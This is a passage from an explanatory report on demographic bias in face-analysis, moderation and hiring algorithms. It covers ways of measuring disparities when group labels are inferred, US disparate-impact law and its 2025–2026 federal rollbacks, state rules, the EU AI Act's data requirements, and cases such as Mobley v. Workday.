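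The audit compares racial groups with equal shares of about 16% each, which don't match the world's population or any obvious target population. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also warn that an imbalance in a dataset does not translate simply into bias in a model. They note that unequal group sizes have only modest effects on programs that read facial expressions, whereas stereotyped pairings in the data can matter a lot. LAION-5B has such pairings, with men over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones. The effect on image generators could be larger, but the audit did not test any.

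### What *Gender Shades* measured

The best-known study of unequal performance on faces is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify a face as male or female. They assembled 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with nearly equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned people.

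| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% wrong | 0.0% wrong |
| Face++ | 34.5% wrong | 0.8% wrong |
| IBM | 34.7% wrong | 0.3% wrong |

These results showed that the programs worked much worse for one group, but not why, because the companies' training data were not public. Darker-skinned women were scarce in public face datasets, so it was reasonable to infer that the companies' data also included too few of them. A follow-up audit in 2019 found that new versions had cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. The failures were therefore avoidable, but the improvement did not identify their cause, because the companies may have changed their data, their models or both.

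*Gender Shades* also did not test whether a program can tell if two photos show the same person, which is what police use face recognition for. A program can misjudge someone's gender and still match that person's photos correctly.

### Changing whose faces are in the data

In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) later measured the effect of varying the training faces. They started with a gender classifier that did badly on a test set of 2,504 mostly East Asian faces. They had it guess the gender of extra faces from the FairFace dataset, then retrained it on the guesses it was most confident about. In the "balanced" versions, they used equal numbers of faces that the classifier had labeled male and female.

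| Extra faces available for training | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 97.9% |
| 12,233 Black faces, balanced | 52.1% | 96.7% |
| 12,287 East Asian faces, balanced | 65.6% | 95.6% |
| 86,744 faces of all groups, not balanced | 54.1% | 97.4% |
| 86,744 faces of all groups, balanced | 77.3% | 82.4% |

The comparison between Black and East Asian faces is the most informative because the method and the number of faces were nearly the same. Adding East Asian faces raised accuracy on women by 17 points, while adding Black faces raised it by less than 4. This is good evidence that a lack of East Asian faces caused some of the errors, though results also vary by chance between training runs. Even so, accuracy remained 30 points lower on women than on men.

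Balancing the guesses across all 86,744 faces helped women much more, but it lowered the results for men by 15 points. As in other cases of rebalancing, some of the gain in equality came from worse results for the group that had been doing well.

Label bias probably limited the improvement, because the classifier was learning from its own guesses and initially mistook about half of the women in the test for men. One version used only photos of 6,141 East Asian women. Accuracy on women rose to 74.6% without balancing but fell to 44.1% with it, because balancing meant that half of the training examples were women the classifier had wrongly labelled male.

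Training on FairFace with its correct gender labels worked better, giving 79.7% accuracy on women and 95.4% on men. When the researchers then added labelled faces from the same collection as the test set, along with some of the original training data, accuracy reached 96% for both.

Collecting more photos of people from an underrepresented group raises a problem of consent. Naggita and colleagues point out that the people in public Flickr photos usually did not take them, so a photographer's licence does not mean the person pictured agreed. A developer who needs more faces from Sierra Leone would mostly find photos taken by visitors, and the people in them may not know the photos are online. About 80% of the African photos in their study were also marked "All Rights Reserved". Recruiting and paying people costs more, but it lets them refuse and can provide pictures of daily life that visitors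 rarely take.

### Face matching and wrongful arrests

When police search for a suspect, facial recognition software compares a photo with a database and returns the most similar faces. A false positive is a match between two different people. In a study published in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photos from government records. When comparing one photo with another, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for White faces. Algorithms have improved since then, so these ratios are a poor guide to today's gaps.

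Some algorithms from Asian developers did not have the large gap between Asian and White faces. This suggests that training data matter, since those developers probably used more Asian faces. But NIST did not examine the training data, and the developers may have differed in other ways. Some of the most accurate algorithms also had very small gaps when searching a database, so large disparities are not inevitable.

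False matches have led to wrongful arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches after software wrongly matched a blurry image from a shop's security camera to his driving licence photo. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match.

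Neither arrest can be traced to a shortage of Black faces in training data. Such a shortage could have made a false match more likely, but so could a poor image, and police decided how much weight to give the result. In Williams's case, they showed his photo to a security contractor who had seen only the recording of the theft. Testing whether training data caused a particular match would require retraining the same algorithm on a different mix of faces and repeating the search.

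The make-up of the police database also affects how many false matches a group faces. Suppose a suspect is not in the database, and each comparison with an innocent person of the same race and sex has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match. Each search will produce an average of 0.2 false matches if the database holds 200,000 such people, and 0.4 if it holds 400,000. A group that is over-represented in police photos therefore faces more false matches even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, and adding more of the group's faces to the training data would not remove that extra risk.

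## Measuring disparate impact and what the law requires

In law, a practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but harms one protected group markedly more than another. Showing this requires comparing many decisions across groups. One wrongful arrest, for example, cannot show that a face-recognition program treats Black people worse than others. To make the comparison, an auditor first has to know who belongs to which group, and social media data seldom include that information.

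### Finding out who belongs to which group

Asking people is the most reliable method, but many decline. Wang and Singh (2023), in *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, asked participants in two American surveys for permission to link their answers to their Twitter accounts. Only 661 of 2,563 people agreed in one survey and 689 of 9,544 in the other. Platforms' own records are incomplete. Facebook requires a gender and a birth date to open an account, while LinkedIn requires neither.

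American employers have better demographic records, because private companies with at least 100 employees must report their workers' race and sex to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the commission voted 2–1 in 2026 to propose ending these reports.

Auditors without such records have to infer demographics. In lending, a common method combines a person's surname with their address. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in a particular neighbourhood. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of being Black (3 / (3 + 1)), provided that surname and neighbourhood are otherwise unrelated. Wang and Singh note that this method can be biased against women who marry outside their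 ethnic group.

### How wrong labels shrink or invent a gap

Suppose the abuse filter that wrongly flags 5% of group A's harmless posts and 10% of group B's is applied to 1,000 harmless posts from each group. A program then guesses each author's group and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the filter flagged the post. It assigns 800 of B's posts and 200 of A's to group B. The filter flagged 80 of those 800 and 10 of those 200, so the measured rate for B is 9%. By the same reasoning, A's is 6%.

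| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Inferred groups, equal in size | 6% | 9% | 3 points |
| Inferred groups, when B writes a tenth of posts | 5.1% | 6.5% | 1.4 points |

The measured gap shrinks most when group B is small, because most of the posts the program assigns to B then come from A. With 9,000 posts from A and 1,000 from B, the program assigns 1,800 of A's posts to B but only 800 of B's own. An auditor could easily dismiss a measured gap of 1.4 points, even though the filter flags B's posts twice as often as A's.

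Wrong labels can also make a gap appear where none exists, if the program's mistakes are related to the filter's decisions. For example, the filter might flag 100 of each group's 1,000 harmless posts, while the program assigns authors to B partly because they use slang that also triggers the filter.

| Posts the program assigns to group B | Flagged posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by A | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
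| Written by B | 90 of 100 | 720 of 900 |

The program assigns 950 posts to group B, and 140 of them are flagged, a rate of 14.7%. Of the other 1,050 posts, 60 are flagged, a rate of 5.7%. The audit would report a gap of 9 percentage points even though the filter treats both groups alike. Studies that infer race or dialect from language, such as those of African American English on Twitter, risk the same error.

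### Repairing a model with inferred gender

Wang and Singh tested whether imperfect labels are good enough to make a model fairer. After dropping people with too few tweets or missing answers, they trained models to predict whether 541 people owned a gun and whether 473 people were willing to get a Covid-19 vaccine. The inputs included tweets, profile text and account statistics, but not gender.

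Men's and women's survey answers differed by only about 5 percentage points on each question, but the most accurate models' predictions for men and women differed by 13 points for guns and 22 for vaccines. Gender could influence the predictions because some of the words and habits the models used also reveal gender.

The researchers then rebalanced the training data. They measured fairness by dividing the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates by the higher, so that 1 means equal rates. For gun ownership, rebalancing by true gender raised the ratio from 0.65 to 0.89. When they instead used a program that inferred gender correctly for 81% of people, the ratio rose to roughly 0.83. For vaccines, rebalancing by inferred gender raised it from 0.68 to roughly 0.78.

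Inferred labels therefore achieved much of the improvement in the gun data. The study also reports that accuracy fell by less than 2%, but the models predicted poorly to begin with. Guessing that nobody owned a gun would have been right for 70% of the people in that dataset, compared with 72% for the best model. Guessing that everyone was willing to have a vaccine would have been right for 85%, compared with 70%. Rebalancing could reduce accuracy more in a model that predicts well. The result may not extend to race either, since Wang and Singh chose gender partly because it is easy to infer.

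### Finding the possible range of a gap

An auditor who doesn't know each person's group can calculate which gaps between groups are compatible with the data, rather than guess. Suppose an employer's software screens 200 applicants from two districts. The auditor knows each district's racial mix and how many of its applicants the software accepted, but not any individual's race.

| District | Black applicants | White applicants | Accepted |
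|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Black | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Mostly White | 10 | 90 | 80 |

At least 50 of the 60 people accepted in the first district must be Black, because only ten White applicants live there. In the second district, the software could have accepted from none to all ten of the Black applicants. Across both districts, it therefore accepted between 50 and 70 of the 100 Black applicants, and between 70 and 90 of the 100 White applicants. The gap between the two acceptance rates could be from zero to 40 percentage points.

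*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2022) shows how to calculate the narrowest such range for several measures of fairness. Adding more applicants from the same two districts would not narrow the range, but adding information that predicts race better would.

Many auditors use shortcuts that produce a single number. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jiahao Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares two of them. The first assigns each person to a group if their estimated probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off. In the two-district example, it would treat everyone in the first district as Black and everyone in the second as White, and report a gap of 20 points. In mortgage data, this method generally exaggerated racial gaps, and the size of the exaggeration depended heavily on the cut-off.

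The second shortcut divides each person between the groups according to the probabilities. Estimated acceptance is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62% for Black applicants and 78% for White ones, a gap of 16 points. This is correct if Black and White applicants from the same district are accepted at the same rate. If White applicants are accepted at a higher rate within each district, the true gap is larger.

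In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn and colleagues (2023) used this weakness to put bounds on the true disparity. They paired the weighted estimate with one from a straight line fitted to the data. In the example, acceptance falls by 20 points as the Black share of a district rises from 10% to 90%, which implies a fall of 25 points between an all-White and an all-Black district. The true gap must be between 16 and 25 points if Black applicants do no better than White applicants from the same district, and applicants of either race do no better in the mostly Black district. Applying the method to US tax records, the researchers found that the government audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

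*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed* (McCartan and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. In a test on North Carolina voter records, the method based on this assumption reduced the error by up to 84% compared with the standard method. All these techniques are harder to use on social media, where many users give neither a full name nor an address.

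Social media do offer information about who knows whom. Liu, Do and colleagues (2023) use the tendency of similar people to form ties in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*. Their method replaces each person's outcome with an average over the whole network that gives the most weight to people with similar connections, then measures how unequal these averages are. If the network were two entirely separate groups, the result would equal the ordinary measure of inequality between them.

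This method protects privacy better than guessing each user's race, and in early experiments it reduced inequality between protected groups without using their labels. But people also form ties over politics, hobbies and other interests, so the measured inequality may not be between protected groups. The method would also be hard to use in court, because it does not identify which group a system harms.

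### The four-fifths rule

Once an auditor has the group labels, the best-known American test is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The rule compares selection rates:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact. If an employer hires 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6.

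The rule can miss a large difference in error rates. In the abuse-filter example, the platform leaves up 95% of group A's harmless posts and 90% of group B's. If "selection" means that a post stays up, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95, and the filter passes easily. But group B's harmless posts are twice as likely to be flagged. Under this definition, any filter that flags no more than 20% of each group's posts will pass, because every group keeps at least 80% and none can keep more than 100%.

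The result also depends on whether posts or users are counted. Suppose each user writes ten harmless posts, and a flag on one post does not affect the chance of a flag on another. About 60% of users in group A would have no post flagged (0.95¹⁰), compared with 35% in group B (0.90¹⁰), a ratio of 0.58. A filter that passes the rule for posts can therefore fail it for users, as this one does once each user has written five posts.

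Wang and Singh similarly warn about choosing between ratios and differences. Rates of 95% and 80% give a ratio of 0.84, which passes, while rates of 20% and 5% give a ratio of 0.25. The difference is 15 percentage points in both cases. An auditor should report both rates so readers can judge which comparison suits the harm.

### Statistical significance

The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size, so courts also consider whether a difference could be due to chance. A common test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error to get *z*. American courts have often treated *z* values above two or three as significant.

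| Outcome compared | People or posts per group | Rates | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts left up | 1,000 | 95% and 90% | 0.95 | 4.2 |
| Harmless posts left up | 100 | 95% and 90% | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Harmless posts left up | 1,000,000 | 95.0% and 94.9% | 0.999 | 3.2 |
| Applicants hired | 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.9 |

With a million posts per group, a difference of one post in a thousand is statistically significant, although few people would notice it. With ten applicants per group, a ratio of 0.60 could easily be due to chance. The Uniform Guidelines treat a smaller difference as important if it is both statistically and practically significant, and they may disregard a larger one that is based on small numbers. Large platforms have so many posts that a gap can rarely be dismissed as chance, so the harder question is whether it is large enough to matter.

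### The three steps in US law

A measured gap does not by itself violate American law. The main model for disparate-impact claims is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements excluded more Black than White workers and had no significant relation to job performance. The Court held that the company could be liable even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

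Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the office that gives legal advice to federal agencies, describes the three steps of a claim:

1. The worker or applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
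3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

At the first step, an applicant must show that the software caused unequal hiring, but doesn't have to show that scarce training data caused the software's errors. Evidence about the data is more useful at the third step. There, the applicant can offer an alternative by showing that retraining on more varied data narrows the gap without making the software worse at predicting job performance.

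Some technical remedies are illegal in hiring. Title VII forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. Separate cut-offs would have eliminated the errors for both groups in the earlier abuse-filter example, but an employer could not set them by race.

The Supreme Court has also recognised disparate-impact claims for age discrimination at work (2005) and for housing (2015), and regulators long applied the same principle to credit. A model that uses social media posts to rank job applicants or choose tenants could therefore lead to such a claim.

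Removing posts generally could not lead to a disparate impact claim, because no federal statute gives users a general right to challenge moderation that affects one race more than another. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from many lawsuits over what they remove, and the Supreme Court treated some moderation decisions as protected speech in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). An abuse filter that wrongly flags twice as many posts in African American English as in other varieties of English may therefore be lawful even if it is unfair.

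### What federal agencies have done since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In the order, as quoted by the Justice Department, he objected to what he called a nearly insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ.

Several agencies then changed their rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department, whose rules cover many police forces, rescinded its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds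 disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department has also issued a final rule on disparate impact (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

These changes matter because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which left enforcement to the agencies. If a police force's face-recognition software or a hospital's depression screening works poorly for one race, the people affected now have one fewer way to challenge it without proving intent to discriminate.

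Financial regulators have made similar changes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rolled back its fair lending rule and then withdrew what it considered an outdated 2020 advisory on lending to underserved communities, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

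For employment, the largest change came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. Its opinion keeps the three steps but makes each easier for employers. Claimants must prove that the specific practice caused the gap. Employers need only show that the practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. Any alternative must work equally well once its cost is considered.

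The cost condition could defeat many complaints about training data. Recruiting more people from an under-represented group to provide training data costs money, so an employer could argue that the resulting model is not an equally effective alternative, even if it is just as accurate and has a smaller gap between groups.

The EEOC has since withdrawn several documents. It rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July and its guidance on criminal background checks in October, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports. The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

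The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. It sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In its July timetable, the agency scheduled final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

These changes don't repeal Title VII. Workers and state agencies can still sue, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. Employers would lose the official method for showing that a test is valid, but they would still have to justify a test that causes a disparate impact. Even after the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, courts might continue to use their principles.

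### The dispute over disparate-impact liability

The main objection to disparate-impact liability is that the threat of lawsuits encourages employers to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis for expecting to lose such a claim.

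The office adds that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so liability based on outcomes alone would amount to a quota. It also objects to the paperwork required to validate a test. Depending on the type of study, employers must document between 19 and 34 items that the Uniform Guidelines label "essential". In the office's view, statistics should mainly be used to reveal likely intentional discrimination.

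Supporters can point to *Griggs*, where the Court read the law as aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives. They can also point to the 1991 Act, which Congress passed partly to restore the meaning "business necessity" had before *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) made disparate impact claims harder to win. The office's lenient reading of that phrase seems hard to reconcile with this purpose. Former leaders of federal agencies have also criticised the opinion as a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that relied on it could still lose a private lawsuit.

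A test based on intent is particularly poorly suited to representation bias. A developer who trains a hiring model on whichever posts are easiest to collect may never think about race or age. The model's errors could still lead an employer to reject a qualified applicant, even if nobody intended them. Disparate-impact law gives the employer a reason to look for such errors.

The objection about race-conscious remedies has some force here too, because developers who rebalance data usually have to sort people by race or sex first. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even neutral measures count as discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance of outcomes. The opinion does not cover training data, so it is unclear whether its reasoning would apply to adding more Black users' posts. There is a reasonable case that it should not, at least when the aim is to make the model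 equally accurate for everyone and no applicant loses a place because of race.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether disparate-impact liability is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a question it avoided in *Ricci*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, considers the question ready for today's very different Court to decide.

### State and local laws

While federal agencies retreat, some states and cities have added protections. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year and to publish impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The city uses the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule but sets no minimum.

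California regulations that took effect in October 2025 confirm that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers disparate impact from automated hiring systems. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, or from using postcodes as a substitute for protected characteristics.

The federal opinion does not remove state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). A company that hires across the country may therefore have to meet the strictest state's rules. However, these state laws mostly regulate the outcomes of hiring tools and do not require training data to match any population.

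### Representative data under the EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates the data directly. Article 10 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk systems, which include those used to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness and dispatch emergency services. Data used to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

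Under the EU AI Act, whether data is representative depends on the system's intended purpose and the people on whom its provider intends it to be used. This group is close to a target population. Developers must also consider the place and setting where the system will operate, so a hiring model trained on American posts might need further data before a company uses it in Poland. The Act sets no minimum representation ratio, and its requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" does not prevent a developer from including more of a small group than its share of the population.

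Article 10 also requires developers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to reduce them and identify gaps in the data. A dataset with the right proportion of older people could therefore still fail to comply if its labels were systematically wrong for them.

Checking for bias may require information about race, health or sexual orientation, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An auditor could therefore ask a group of volunteers for their ethnicity instead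 of guessing everyone's from their names, though the provider would have to justify collecting it.

These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The second group could include a depression screening tool that counts as a medical device.

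Ordinary abuse filters are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. The breakdown could reveal that a filter works badly in Hungarian, but not that it works badly for a dialect or for a language that is not official in the EU, such as Arabic.

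### Court cases so far

The best-known American case about automated hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

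Workday supplies hiring software but does not make the job offers. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the company could still be liable as an agent of the employers that use the software. In 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The court refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the case now includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law.

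Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge found this "odd" and suggested the argument could expose the company to the laws of every other state, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. These rulings concern who can sue and under which laws. They did not decide whether the software discriminates or whether its training data were unrepresentative. The age claim is less exposed to the federal policy change because the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly does not address age discrimination.

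In 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of using algorithms that showed housing adverts to some racial groups and not others. Meta settled and agreed to build a system that compares the people who see a housing advert with those eligible to see it. That system estimates users' race from surnames and location, so it has the weaknesses of inferred demographics. The complaint concerned Meta's use of protected characteristics to target adverts, not missing groups in the data.

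In *Newman v. Google*, Black and Hispanic video makers alleged that YouTube's algorithms restricted their videos because of their race. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the plaintiffs' comparisons with other people's videos were too weak to make the claim plausible. Other outsiders who suspect a moderation system of bias are likely to have the same difficulty finding strong enough comparisons.

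No reported ruling in the United States or the European Union appears to have depended on whether social media data was representative. Claimants rarely see a company's training data until a case is well advanced, and American law does not require them to explain why a model works worse for their group. A court could therefore find that a hiring model had an unlawful disparate impact without deciding whether a shortage of data caused it.
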